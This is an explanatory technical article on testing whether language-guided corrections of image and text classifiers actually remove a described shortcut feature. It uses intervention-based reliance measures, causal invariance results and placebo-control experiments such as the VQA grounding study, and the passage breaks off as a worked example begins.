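# Verifying that a language-guided correction removed a shortcut rather than adding generic robustness

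## Shortcuts, corrections from text, and the two explanations of a gain

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in a model's training data but not under the conditions where the model is used. For example, a classifier meant to recognise birds may learn to recognise the lake behind them. Other names for this include "spurious correlation" and "Clever Hans behaviour", after a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading its questioners' faces. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey that brings these terms together, lists pneumonia detectors that depended on hospital identifiers and image classifiers that depended on a photographer's tag.

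One way to remove a shortcut from a classifier is to describe it in words. Somebody writes down what the classifier's mistakes have in common, such as "water background", and an automatic procedure uses the phrase to decide which training examples to reweight, edit or generate. Retraining the classifier this way is a language-guided correction, and the feature that the phrase names is the described feature. Accuracy on the hard cases often rises afterwards, but it is harder than it looks to establish that the gain came from the classifier no longer using the described feature.

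### A bird classifier and its four groups

The standard example is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made by pasting photographs of birds onto photographs of landscapes. The classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Two labels and two backgrounds give four groups, which are very unequal in the 4,795 training images:

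| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

The core feature, meaning what the label describes, is the bird. But a rule that used only the background would be right on 95 percent of these images and wrong on the other 240.

Ordinary training does little to discourage such a rule. Empirical risk minimization (ERM), the usual method and the uncorrected baseline in this field, picks the model with the lowest average loss over all training examples, and the 56 waterbirds on land are barely more than one percent of those examples. Sagawa and colleagues' ERM model reached 97.3 percent average accuracy on test images, but its worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any single group, was only 60.0 percent. The same model classified every training image correctly, including the 56, so it had fitted the exceptions without learning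 a rule that carried over to new ones.

### Two retraining methods and the recurring datasets

Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues studied, minimizes the average loss of the worst-performing group instead of the average loss over all examples. Whichever group has the highest loss therefore gets more weight in training. The method needs a group label for every training example, so somebody must already have identified the shortcut and annotated it.

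Last-layer retraining on balanced groups, or deep feature reweighting (DFR), takes less compute. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, train a network with ERM, then replace its final linear layer with one fitted on a small set in which all groups are equally large. On Waterbirds this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9 to 92.9 percent. They argue that ERM networks learn the core feature but the final layer gives the background too much weight. DFR leaves the rest of the network unchanged, including whatever it encodes about the background.

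Besides Waterbirds, the same few datasets turn up again and again:

- CelebA contains celebrity faces. The label is blond hair and the shortcut is gender, with 1,387 blond men among 162,770 training images.
- UrbanCars contains cars and has two shortcuts at once, the background and a co-occurring object.
- MNLI (also MultiNLI) contains pairs of sentences. The model decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither, and negation words are a shortcut to "contradiction".
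- HANS is a challenge set for models trained on MNLI. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built it around another shortcut, the overlap in words between the two sentences.
- CivilComments contains online comments, toxic or not, with mentions of gender, religion and other identities as the shortcut.

### From a phrase to a corrected model

The reweighting route adds no new images. It uses an image-text model such as CLIP, which maps images and text to vectors in a shared space, where the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how well an image matches a description. Each training image is scored against the description, and a threshold separates matches from non-matches. Retraining then weights the two groups differently. For instance, *Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024) minimizes the larger of their two average losses. This amounts to Group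 DRO with groups inferred from a description, so the groups are only as accurate as CLIP's scores for that description.

Reweighting causes problems when group sizes are very unequal. For the 56 waterbirds on land to count as much as the 1,057 on water, each one on land needs nearly nineteen times the weight. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) warns that such weights can make training unstable, and uses new samples for the small groups instead.

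In the augmentation route, a description of the shortcut goes to an image editor or generator, which produces pictures of the class without the described feature, such as waterbirds in a forest. A filter, often another vision-language model, rejects pictures in which the bird itself has changed. The remaining pictures are added to the training set or replace part of it, and the classifier is retrained. Models can also supply the description. In *ASPIRE*, by Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2023), a captioning model describes training images, a language model picks out the objects and the background, and an editor removes or replaces them one at a time. If the classifier fails when one is missing, *ASPIRE* treats it as a suspected shortcut. A generator adapted to the edited images then makes new ones. *SAGE* (2026) uses synthetic images both as extra training data and as a balanced set for reweighting.

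The filter can wrongly pass an edit that damaged the core feature or one that left the described feature in place. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, measured both errors for an automatic pipeline with generated edits. At most 0.3 percent of the edits damaged the object, but only 14 to 43 percent of the accepted ones changed the kind of background. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds nevertheless rose from 74.1 percent under ERM to 80.0 percent. The minority of successful edits may have produced the entire gain, but we can't tell from the accuracy figure alone.

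### Two explanations of the same gain

When the hard group improves after a correction, the classifier may be using the background less, or it may have become better at hard cases in general while using the background as much as before.

A stylized linear model that Alavi analyses illustrates the difference. Each feature raises or lowers the score for the correct label, and these contributions add up. Let *c* be the contribution from the bird and *b* the contribution from the background. The total is *c* + *b* on ordinary images and *c* − *b* on images with misleading backgrounds, and the classifier is right when the total is positive. Suppose *c* = 2 and *b* = 3. Images with misleading backgrounds then score −1 and are misclassified. A correction can raise their score to +1 either by cutting *b* to 1 or by raising *c* to 4 and leaving *b* unchanged. Accuracy on these images is the same either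 way. Real networks are not linear, but the model roughly fits the Waterbirds dataset. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network's scores on Waterbirds come close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and for the background alone.

A gain is generic robustness if it would have occurred without the content of the description. Several parts of a correction can produce such a gain, because they change along with the description.

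The amount of data is the obvious candidate in the augmentation route. Ghosh and colleagues also tried generated images from a method that does not target shortcuts, and these lifted ERM's worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 43.4 to 45.7 percent. Their own images took it to 50.5. So roughly a third of the gain was available without any attempt to remove the shortcut. (Another generic method made things worse, at 36.2.)

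Class balance is less obvious and probably more important. The smallest group in Waterbirds, waterbirds on land, has a misleading background, but it also belongs to the rarer class, since fewer than a quarter of the training birds are waterbirds. Blond men in CelebA are also in the rarer class, as only 15 percent of the faces are blond. A model that favours the common label will do badly on these groups whether or not it uses the shortcut, so balancing the classes helps them directly. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, found that sampling the classes equally often, with no information about the shortcut, raised worst-group accuracy on CivilComments from 61.3 to 67.5 percent and the average over four datasets from 73.5 to 76.2. Balancing by discarding examples of the larger class instead lowered the average to 69.6.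 The two explanations can also overlap, because balancing may itself make the classifier rely less on the background. In that case, the description did not cause the reduction in shortcut use.

The effect of the loss function is also hard to separate from the effect of training length. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues got 41.1 percent worst-group accuracy from Group DRO trained to convergence, the same as from ERM. With the same loss and group labels, stopping training early raised Group DRO to 88.3 percent. A network that fits every training example has almost no loss left in any group, so a worst-group objective has almost nothing to reduce. Early stopping did not help ERM, which fell to 25.0 percent. Comparing a corrected run with a baseline on the same training schedule may therefore still be unfair if the schedule suits only one of them.

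The last rival is the choice of the best run. Researchers try many settings and keep one, and it matters a great deal which accuracy they look at when they choose. The following worst-group accuracies all come from plain ERM on the same type of network, a ResNet-50, with no correction of any kind:

| Source | How the run was trained or chosen | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | to convergence, standard regularization | 60.0 | 41.1 |
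| Alavi | last epoch | 74.1 | 44.8 |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | no group labels in training or validation | 74.9 | 46.9 |
| Idrissi and colleagues | best of 50 settings, by worst-group validation accuracy | 85.5 | 79.7 |

The spread is 25 points on Waterbirds and almost 39 on CelebA, larger than many of the gains that papers attribute to a correction. Idrissi and colleagues checked the cause in their own experiments and found that ERM lost 15.6 points of worst-group accuracy over the four datasets when they chose runs by average validation accuracy rather than worst-group accuracy. A correction tuned on worst-group accuracy will therefore look good next to a baseline that was not.

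If only the mix of the four groups shifts after deployment, it doesn't matter which explanation of the hard group's improvement is true, because overall accuracy cannot fall below the worst group's. It does matter if backgrounds become more prominent than any in the test set. If the background signal in the example above grows by half, the corrected classifier with *c* = 2 and *b* = 1 still gets the hard images right, at +0.5. The one with *c* = 4 and *b* = 3 drops to −0.5 and loses its gain.

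Retraining on new data carries a similar risk, because the shortcut may be stronger in that data. Kirichenko and colleagues trained ERM models on versions of Waterbirds in which the background agreed with the label 50, 95 or 100 percent of the time. Worst-group accuracy was 91.9, 73.8 and 38.4 percent, respectively. A method whose gain comes from something other than correcting the shortcut has no particular protection against this risk.

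A model that relies on a shortcut can do worse than chance on examples where the shortcut points to the wrong answer. In MNLI, 2,158 examples support the word-overlap rule and 261 contradict it. McCoy and colleagues tested four models that did well on MNLI. On the HANS cases where overlap points to the wrong answer, the models mostly scored below 10 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

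The usual evaluation is not designed to separate the two explanations. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, corrections are typically tested by measuring accuracy on data without the shortcut, and only some studies also compare the model's use of the shortcut before and after the correction. The survey criticizes the accuracy test because it mainly confirms that a model avoids specific known shortcuts. The test does not show whether the model now relies on the core feature or on another shortcut that nobody has identified.

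Even for a known shortcut, the test can mislead if "without the shortcut" means only that the feature is absent. Kirichenko and colleagues tested their models on images of birds against a plain grey background. The model trained on data with no exceptions, which had scored 38.4 percent on its worst group, scored about 94 percent on these images, almost the same as the model trained on balanced data. Yet it still misclassified most birds shown against a misleading background.

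## What reduced reliance means, and why accuracy does not show it

Plain grey backgrounds were a weak test because they removed the background instead of making it misleading. A test of reliance has to switch the described feature from one value to the other, keep the core feature fixed, and measure how much the model's output changes.

### A definition by intervention

A model's reliance on the background is the average of |*f*(*x*₁) − *f*(*x*₀)| over many pairs of images that differ only in the background, where *f* is the model's output. For example, *x*₁ could be a photograph of a waterbird on a lake, and *x*₀ a copy with the same bird in the same place but on land.

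*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) proposed a closely related quantity, the average output when someone sets a concept to "present" minus the average output when someone sets it to "absent". Comparing existing photographs of lakes and forests would not measure the same thing, because the two groups also tend to show different birds, and the comparison would mix the effect of the background with the effect of the birds.

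Goyal and colleagues' definition keeps the sign of each difference, so opposite effects can cancel. For instance, adding "not" makes "good" negative and "bad" positive, so the average effect of the word could be near zero in a model that depends on it heavily. *CEBaB* (2022), which applies the idea to language models, defines an absolute effect to measure magnitude, in addition to the effect on an individual input and the average effect. Taking the absolute value pair by pair, as above, prevents the cancellation. But accidental side effects of the editing no longer cancel either, so even an irrelevant edit will give a number above zero.

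Any measurement of reliance also depends on how the image was edited. Replacing a forest with a photograph of the sea and painting the forest blue are different interventions, and a model may respond to only one of them. For this reason, Goyal and colleagues include the process that generates the images in their definition.

A classifier that gives the same answer to every image relies on nothing in the image. Low reliance on a shortcut is therefore an improvement only if the classifier still classifies images well.

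### Correlations, accuracy gaps and encoded features

A feature can predict the label in the training data without the model using it. Goyal and colleagues trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones in a dataset where 90 percent of the horizontal bars were red and 90 percent of the vertical bars were green. With enough training data, changing a bar's colour did not change the network's prediction. TCAV, an interpretability method that scores a concept's importance to a model, still gave colour a score of 1.0, compared with zero for a network trained on balanced colours.

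The same thing happens with real text. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) collected ten surface features that are each correlated with a particular label in MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, and tested whether two language models trained on it, BERT and RoBERTa, used them. They had another model rewrite sentences to remove a feature while keeping the relation between the two sentences. They counted a feature as used if removing it lowered the probability of the associated label significantly and by more than 0.03. BERT used nine of the ten features and RoBERTa used six. Neither used the pairing of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although the odds of its label were ten times as high with the pairing as without it. If a correction is justified only by a correlation in the data, the model may therefore not be using the shortcut that the correction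 is meant to remove.

Accuracy gaps between groups are closer to reliance, since they at least involve the model. In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) sorted the images in each class of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, by how strongly they showed cues such as the water around an otter. They measured bias as the drop in accuracy from the images with strong cues to those with weak ones. This measure has the advantage of needing no editing, but the two sets of images differ in more than the cue, and in some classes accuracy was actually lower when the cue was present. Some of these cues were even more strongly associated with another class, so the model may well have been using them. In other cases the images were mislabelled or contained several objects, which has nothing to do with reliance. Gaps can also narrow without general performance improving. *Think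 Twice* (2023) found that methods for debiasing question-answering models often narrowed such gaps while accuracy on other datasets fell.

Finally, a network can encode a feature even if its output does not depend on that feature. *BiasFlow* (2026), a method that pulls the average representations of different groups together during training, therefore presents its representation measurements as a complement to worst-group accuracy, not as evidence about causal reliance.

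### Four classifiers compared

A constructed example shows why accuracy does not measure reliance. As before, the bird contributes *c* to the score for the correct label, and the background adds or subtracts *b*. The score is a logit, which the classifier converts into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−logit)). A logit of zero gives a probability of 50 percent, and the classifier is right when the logit is positive.

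Correction A cuts the contribution of the background. Correction B strengthens that of the bird. Correction C halves both.

| | *c* | *b* | Logit, agreeing | Logit, conflicting | Conflict images | Logit shift | Probability shift | *b*/*c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 | wrong | 4 | 0.68 | 2 |
| Correction A | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | right | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.2 |
| Correction B | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | right | 4 | 0.26 | 0.67 |
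| Correction C | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | wrong | 2 | 0.44 | 2 |

The shifts are the changes in output when somebody switches the background and leaves the bird alone. For the logit this is always 2*b*.

A and B classify every image correctly, so accuracy on these images cannot distinguish them. But only A reduced the background's contribution. In B, switching the background still moves the logit by 4, as it did under ERM.

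Measuring the shift in probability instead of accuracy does not solve the problem. The shift falls from 0.68 to 0.26 under B because the curve that turns logits into probabilities flattens at high confidence. B's confidence in the bird is so high that the bird's probability drops only from 0.99 to 0.73 when the background conflicts with it.

In case C, halving both contributions makes the classifier less confident but changes none of its decisions, including the wrong ones. The logit shift and the probability shift still fall. Stronger regularization can have a similar effect, so a smaller shift after retraining may only mean that the outputs have shrunk.

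### Absolute reliance, relative reliance and changed decisions

Interpreting the example requires choosing whether reliance means the size of the shift, its size relative to the core feature's effect, or how often the decision changes.

Absolute reliance, measured in logits, best matches the claim that a correction reduced the use of the background. In the example it depends on *b* alone, so improving the recognition of birds cannot lower it. For a similar reason, Alavi ranks suspected shortcuts by the average absolute change in logits, which in the stylized linear model orders them by how strongly each one affects the output. But logits have no fixed unit. C halves the shift without changing any decision, so absolute reliance before and after retraining can be compared only if the overall scale of the logits has stayed the same.

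Relative reliance removes the scale. The ratio *b*/*c* is 2 for both ERM and C, which correctly shows that C changed nothing of importance. The ratio also determines accuracy here, since the classifier gets the conflict images right whenever the ratio is below 1. Two studies that test image classifiers by adding noise to parts of an image normalize for a related reason. A model that tolerates noise well loses little accuracy wherever the noise goes, and so appears to treat the object and the background alike. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) takes the gap between accuracy with noise on the background and accuracy with noise on the object, and divides it by the largest gap possible at the model's general level of robustness. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022) uses a similar normalization. If the two accuracies are 95 and 85 percent,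 the largest possible gap is 20 points, so the model's gap of 10 is half the maximum. If they are 60 and 50 percent, the largest possible gap is 90 points, and the same gap of 10 is only a ninth of the maximum.

But *b*/*c* can also fall because *c* grew, as in B, where it drops from 2 to 0.67 while *b* stays the same. A drop in relative reliance therefore supports only the weaker claim that the background now matters less compared with the bird, not that the classifier uses the background less.

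A forced choice between two cues is even weaker evidence. In a well-known experiment, researchers gave networks pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. The networks mostly named the texture, and many people concluded that they rely on texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, suppressed one cue at a time instead. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80 percent of its original accuracy when they smoothed the texture away, but only 28 percent when they shuffled small patches to destroy local shapes. They point out that the texture in the original pictures covered the background as well as the object, which may have made it the more prominent cue. Accuracy on birds with misleading backgrounds is the same kind of forced choice, so it only shows whether *c* or *b* is larger.

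The third version counts changed decisions. *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Transformer-Based NLI Models* (2024) scores each edited pair 1 if the edit changes the predicted label and 0 otherwise, then averages the scores. This average doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, and it is easy to interpret because people affected by a model, such as loan applicants, care about the decision and not the logit. It also reveals that C's decisions change as often as ERM's. However, it misses any change in the logit that doesn't cross the decision threshold, so A and B both score zero. A low rate supports the claim that switching the background rarely changes the label on images like those tested, but it is weak evidence about images with a stronger background or a less visible bird.

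The experimenter needs two numbers to separate all four classifiers for the right reason: the shift from swapping the background, and the shift from swapping the bird while holding the background fixed (2*c* in the example). Under ERM the shifts for background and bird are 4 and 2. They become 0.4 and 2 under A, 4 and 6 under B, and 2 and 1 under C. A paper that claims its correction removed a shortcut should show the pattern of A, in which the response to the described feature falls but the response to the core feature does not. Changed decisions are useful additional evidence, but they can't establish that claim on their own.

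### Zero reliance and what group accuracies can establish

In the limiting case, changing the feature never changes the output. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call a predictor *f* counterfactually invariant to a feature *Z* if *f*(*X*(*z*)) = *f*(*X*(*z*′)) for all values *z* and *z*′, except in cases of probability zero. Here *X*(*z*) is the input that would have existed if *Z* had been *z*. A model that predicts star ratings from film reviews violates this condition, in one of their examples, because its prediction changes when a romantic lead's name replaces a comedy actor's.

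A model can show zero reliance under a particular edit and still fail this condition, because changing *Z* may change other things in turn. Veitch and colleagues describe enthusiastic reviewers who write longer, more detailed and therefore more helpful reviews. A model that predicts helpfulness from length is not invariant to sentiment, since a less enthusiastic reviewer would have written less. But if the test only swaps positive adjectives for negative ones, the length stays the same and the model passes. The test designer has to decide whether length belongs to the core.

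Ordinary datasets contain no counterfactual copies, so Veitch and colleagues looked for patterns that an invariant predictor must show in observed data. The pattern depends on the causal structure. If the label causes the input, as when annotators write a sentence to contradict another, the predictions must be statistically independent of *Z* among examples with the same label. If the input causes the label and a hidden common cause links the label to *Z*, the predictions must be independent of *Z* overall.

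They then trained models with a penalty for departing from one pattern or the other. One test used clothing reviews in which they had altered the words "the" and "a" to carry a shortcut. The suitable penalty reduced the share of decisions that changed to 1.4 percent, while the unsuitable one reduced it to 2.8 percent at best. On unaltered reviews, the unsuitable penalty could make a model more sensitive to the edits.

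These independence patterns are necessary for invariance but not sufficient. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, proved that no set of them bounds how often a prediction would stay the same if *Z* were switched. Suppose a classifier labels half of the images on water and half of those on land "waterbird". Its predictions are statistically independent of the background, but it might either not use the background at all or use it in such a way that switching the background would flip the label of every bird.

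Equal accuracy on both backgrounds, within each class, is the pattern for the case in which the label shapes the input, but on its own it proves nothing about reliance. Combined with the level of accuracy, it limits how many decisions can change when the background is switched. By the formula of Fawkes and Evans, if the classifier is right on 90 percent of waterbirds on either background, and the same kinds of bird appear on both, switching the background can change at most 20 percent of its decisions. At 100 percent accuracy, it can change none. However, even perfect accuracy does not limit the logit shift, so B can be perfectly accurate and still rely on the background as much as ERM does.

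### When zero is the wrong target

Backgrounds are a convenient example because they have no bearing on what kind of bird a photo shows, but many features that papers call shortcuts are relevant to the task. Negation words are a known shortcut in MNLI, yet a model that did not rely on them at all could not do the task. For example, "the debt will grow" and "the debt will not grow" contradict each other only because of the word "not".

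*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) separates the cases with two probabilities from the theory of causation. The probability of necessity is the chance that changing the feature would change the label, among examples that have both the feature and the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label, among examples that have neither. A director's name in a film review has a low probability of both, so a model should ignore it. Negation is often necessary for a contradiction but rarely sufficient, so a model is at fault if it treats negation as sufficient and ignores the rest of the sentence.

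They tested the effect of removing a necessary feature. They used iterative null-space projection, which trains a linear classifier to predict the feature from the model's representation, deletes the direction the classifier used, and repeats. They applied this to RoBERTa models trained on data in which the feature and the label were independent. One feature was the word overlap between the two sentences, which is usually necessary for entailment. The other was a pair of exclamation marks they had added to MNLI. After about 300 rounds, the classifier could recover little information about the overlap, and accuracy on the hardest group had dropped sharply. Removing the exclamation-mark feature did not cause a comparable drop.

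An alternative for a necessary feature is to keep it and change its surroundings so that the label changes, as HANS does for word overlap. But the new surroundings can add other difficulties. On sentence pairs with high overlap but no entailment, RoBERTa was right 56.2 percent of the time in HANS and 93.6 percent in MNLI's development set. Joshi and colleagues attribute the difference to constructions such as the passive voice, which HANS requires and MNLI rarely contains. A low score on HANS therefore reflects unfamiliar grammar as well as reliance on overlap.

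An accuracy gap between groups also does not have to come from a correlation. Models trained only on high-overlap pairs, with balanced labels, still did badly on low-overlap pairs. Entailment between sentences that share few words often depends on world knowledge, and the training data had given the models little practice in using it.

For such features, a better target is for the output to change when the right answer changes and stay the same otherwise. Ravuru and Srivastava follow this rule by removing a phrase while preserving the label, and 94 of the 100 edits they audited did preserve it. They also tried this on sentiment words, which predict the label very well, in film reviews. Because the edits had to keep the sentiment, the average probability moved by less than 0.01, and none of the 13 features they tested counted as a shortcut. When several suspect features occur in one sentence,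 the edit usually removes them together, so the measured effect is only an upper limit for each.

### When a feature cannot be switched alone

The definition assumes that someone can change the described feature and nothing else. Goyal and colleagues state the same assumption and note that it can fail if concepts exclude one another. It holds almost perfectly for Waterbirds, since anyone can paste the same birds onto new backgrounds.

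CelebA, where gender is the shortcut to hair colour, has no such layers. Turning a photograph of a woman into one of a man may change the jaw, the make-up and the length of the hair, and quite possibly its shade. Alavi therefore offers no exact edits for this dataset, and generated edits did not fill the gap. In one of three runs, an automatic audit rejected the direct edit of gender and kept only "beard" and an irrelevant feature. The other two runs kept no edits. Adding a beard is a valid intervention, but it measures reliance on beards. A figure for "reliance on gender" in CelebA therefore measures reliance on some set of visible traits, and it means little unless the paper lists them.

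Full counterfactual invariance may be unattainable here. Fawkes and Evans show that in almost all causal models with discrete variables, an invariant function can only use inputs that the feature does not influence. If gender influences everything in a portrait to some degree, only a constant function is invariant. Veitch and colleagues saw this in practice on MNLI, where too strong a penalty made their model give the same answer to every input and its worst-group accuracy fell to zero. A more modest test stipulates that hair colour stays fixed while a stated list of other traits changes, and a classifier can pass it and still be useful.

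When a model relies on two shortcuts, one can also compensate for the other. In an example of Alavi's, the core contributes 1 to the score and two shortcuts contribute 0.8 each, for a total of 2.6. Switching either shortcut lowers the score to 1.0 and leaves the decision unchanged, but switching both lowers it to −0.6 and makes the classifier wrong. Counting changed decisions one shortcut at a time would therefore miss the model's reliance on both. In an experiment with eight redundant shortcuts, a test based on changed decisions found none of them in three of five runs, whereas a test based on logits found all eight.

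Measuring logits can still miss reliance on a shortcut. A network might respond to whichever of two cues is present, so its output changes only when both are removed. If a dataset is known to have two shortcuts, as UrbanCars does with its backgrounds and co-occurring objects, it is safest to switch each one separately and also both together.

### Which feature is the shortcut

Everything so far assumes that somebody knows which feature is the core, but nobody can learn this from the training data. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this with two binary features. The first agrees with the label 75 percent of the time and the second 85 percent.

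These data could come from a process in which the first feature determines the label, with 25 percent noise, while the second is only correlated with the label, matching it in 80 percent of cases in one environment and 90 percent in the other. They could also come from a process in which the second feature determines the label, with 15 percent noise, while the first matches the label in 80 percent of cases in one environment and 70 percent in the other. When the environments are pooled in equal parts, each combination of features and label occurs at the same rate under both processes, even though the feature that is safe to use in one is the shortcut in the other.

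Both versions use handwritten digits, with the digit's shape as the first feature and its colour as the second. In the test data, the unstable feature matched the label only 10 percent of the time.

| Test accuracy (%) | Shape is stable | Colour is stable |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| EIIL, which infers the environments from the data | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM, which is given the environments | 66.4 | 84.7 |

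EIIL appears to succeed in one column and fail badly in the other because it assumes that whatever ERM learns first is the shortcut. That assumption is right for the digits for which shape is the stable feature and wrong for the others. Only IRM, which had extra information, did well on both. Lin and colleagues also prove more generally that, for data of this kind, another generating process with different stable features can always produce the same distribution.

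Alavi's version of the result makes its consequence for accuracy clear. When the core and a single shortcut disagree, exchanging their roles reverses the correct label. Any classifier's accuracies on these conflict images under the two histories therefore add up to 100 percent.

In a language-guided correction, the description identifies the feature that should not count. Treating "water background" as a shortcut is a judgement that depends on the classifier's purpose. As *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* observes, if the task were to sort photographs by habitat, the background would be relevant and the bird would be the spurious feature. Switching the background measures how much a classifier relies on it for either task. But if the description names the wrong feature, a correction can reduce reliance on that feature as intended and still make the classifier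 worse.

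## Placebo controls: does the content of the guidance matter?

A researcher can also name the wrong feature on purpose. Suppose a correction for "water background" raises worst-group accuracy by eight points, and the same correction for "watermark in the corner", on images without watermarks, raises it by seven. Then only one of the eight points depends on the content of the description.

This comparison is a placebo control, named after the sugar pills in drug trials. The placebo run puts guidance with no relevant information through the same pipeline, with the same data, training schedule and number of settings tried. The gain then splits into two parts:

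real − baseline = (placebo − baseline) + (real − placebo)

The first part is generic, and only the second counts as an effect of the content. The guidance doesn't have to be text; in the clearest precedent, it was a set of importance scores for parts of an image.

### Visual question answering with meaningless cues

In visual question answering, a model receives an image and a question about it, such as "Is this food sweet?", and chooses an answer. For a given type of question, some answers are much more common than others, so a model can do well with the shortcut of guessing them from the question alone. In the dataset VQA-CPv2, the answer frequencies differ between training and test. For example, "no" is the more common answer to yes-or-no questions in training, and "yes" is more common in the test. In VQAv2, the ordinary version, the frequencies stay the same.

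HINT and SCR were meant to make models use the relevant part of the image. Both rely on human cues about which regions matter, which HINT takes from maps of people's attention and SCR from their written explanations. Both use gradients to measure how sensitive the model's answer is to each region. HINT penalizes the model when its ranking of the regions differs from the human one. SCR penalizes it when the correct answer is more sensitive to an unimportant region than to an important one, and when the region that most affects the correct answer affects a wrong answer even more. Both methods raised accuracy on VQA-CPv2 by 8 to 10 points.

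Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested whether the human cues were responsible. They fine-tuned the same pretrained model with four kinds of cue: the human scores, the inverted scores (one minus the human score), random scores that stayed fixed, and random scores redrawn in every epoch, or pass through the data. They also tried a loss that uses no cues at all and simply pushes the score of every possible answer towards zero, including the correct one. The accuracies are averages over five runs:

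| Training | VQA-CPv2, training | VQA-CPv2, test | VQAv2, validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 84.0 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| HINT, human cues | 73.9 | 48.2 | 61.3 |
| HINT, inverted | 71.2 | 48.0 | 60.3 |
| HINT, fixed random | 72.0 | 48.1 | 59.5 |
| HINT, random per epoch | 71.9 | 48.1 | 59.4 |
| SCR, human cues | 75.9 | 49.1 | 61.3 |
| SCR, inverted | 75.7 | 49.2 | 59.1 |
| SCR, fixed random | 70.0 | 49.1 | 61.4 |
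| SCR, random per epoch | 69.6 | 49.2 | 61.5 |
| No cues, scores pushed to zero | 78.0 | 48.9 | 62.6 |

HINT gained 8.1 points with human cues and 8.0 with fixed random ones, so the content of the cues accounts for 0.1 points of the gain. The inverted cues are even stronger evidence than the random ones. They contain all the information in the human scores with the direction reversed, so they are not really a placebo. If the gain had come from attending to the right regions, the inverted cues should have hurt performance.

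Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gain to regularization. All the methods lowered training accuracy on VQA-CPv2 by 6 to 14 points, and they argue that the models forgot some of the answer frequencies they had learned. Forgetting helps when the frequencies change, but on VQAv2, where they don't, every method lowered validation accuracy by about 2 to 5 points. The results by answer type fit this account. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions rose from 41.1 percent to between 65 and 75, while accuracy on questions about numbers stayed between 11 and 14. Such gains are easy on VQA-CPv2 because, as *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) points out, the answer frequencies in the test set are roughly the inverse of those in training, so even a method that guesses at random can exploit the reversal.

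The models also tended to get the same questions right. HINT with human cues agreed with each of its three control versions (both right or both wrong) on 90 to 92 percent of test questions. Two unrelated models with these accuracies would agree on about half. But the control versions agreed with one another more often, on 94 to 97 percent, so the human cues probably did change some answers. Confirming this would require knowing how often two runs with the same cues but different random seeds agree, which the paper's table does not include.

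### What the human cues did change

SCR's totals with human and random cues are equal because two differences cancel out. On questions whose answer is neither yes, no nor a number, SCR scored 48.0 percent with human cues and 45.1 with random ones, which is below the baseline's 47.2. On yes-or-no questions, it scored higher with random cues (74.7 percent) than with human ones (70.3). With a different mix of questions, the total for human cues would have been higher or lower than the total for random ones.

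Shrestha and colleagues also measured grounding, meaning whether an answer depended on the relevant part of the image. They counted a correct answer as improperly grounded if the region it was most sensitive to was not among the three most relevant ones. Human cues gave the lowest rates of improper grounding, so they had some effect, but the rates were still 70 percent for HINT and 80 percent for SCR. They also measured the rank correlation between the model's sensitivities and the human scores. For HINT, the correlation was 0.10 with human cues, 0.05 to 0.06 with random ones and 0.01 for the baseline, which also suggests that human cues had some effect. The SCR results don't support this, because inverted cues gave a higher correlation than human ones.

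The content of guidance can therefore change how a model arrives at its answers without changing how many are right. If a placebo run matches the accuracy of a correction meant to remove a shortcut, the accuracy gain is no evidence that the correction removed it. The correction may still have reduced the model's reliance on the shortcut, so the experimenter has to measure reliance in both runs, for instance by switching the background behind the same birds.

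### Testing whether two runs are equal

Shrestha and colleagues checked whether the small differences between the kinds of cue were real by dividing test questions into 5,000 subsets, averaging each subset's accuracy over the five runs, and applying Welch's t-test. The p-value was 0.3 or more for every comparison between two kinds of cue and zero for every comparison with the baseline.

A p-value of 0.3 means that the data are compatible with no difference, but they may also be compatible with a difference large enough to matter. Because the results were averaged over runs before the test, it only covers variation between questions. It indicates whether these particular trained models would differ on new questions, but not whether the result would hold after retraining. The latter is usually more important for the corrections in this field, because worst-group accuracy can vary a lot between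 training runs.

An equivalence test is the proper tool for claiming that two methods perform equally. The experimenter first sets a margin, the largest difference too small to matter. Two one-sided tests then check whether the data rule out the real guidance being better or worse than the placebo by at least the margin. In practice, the experimenter computes a 90 percent confidence interval for the difference and checks that all of it lies within the margin.

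Here is a constructed example with worst-group accuracies from five seeds. A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples.

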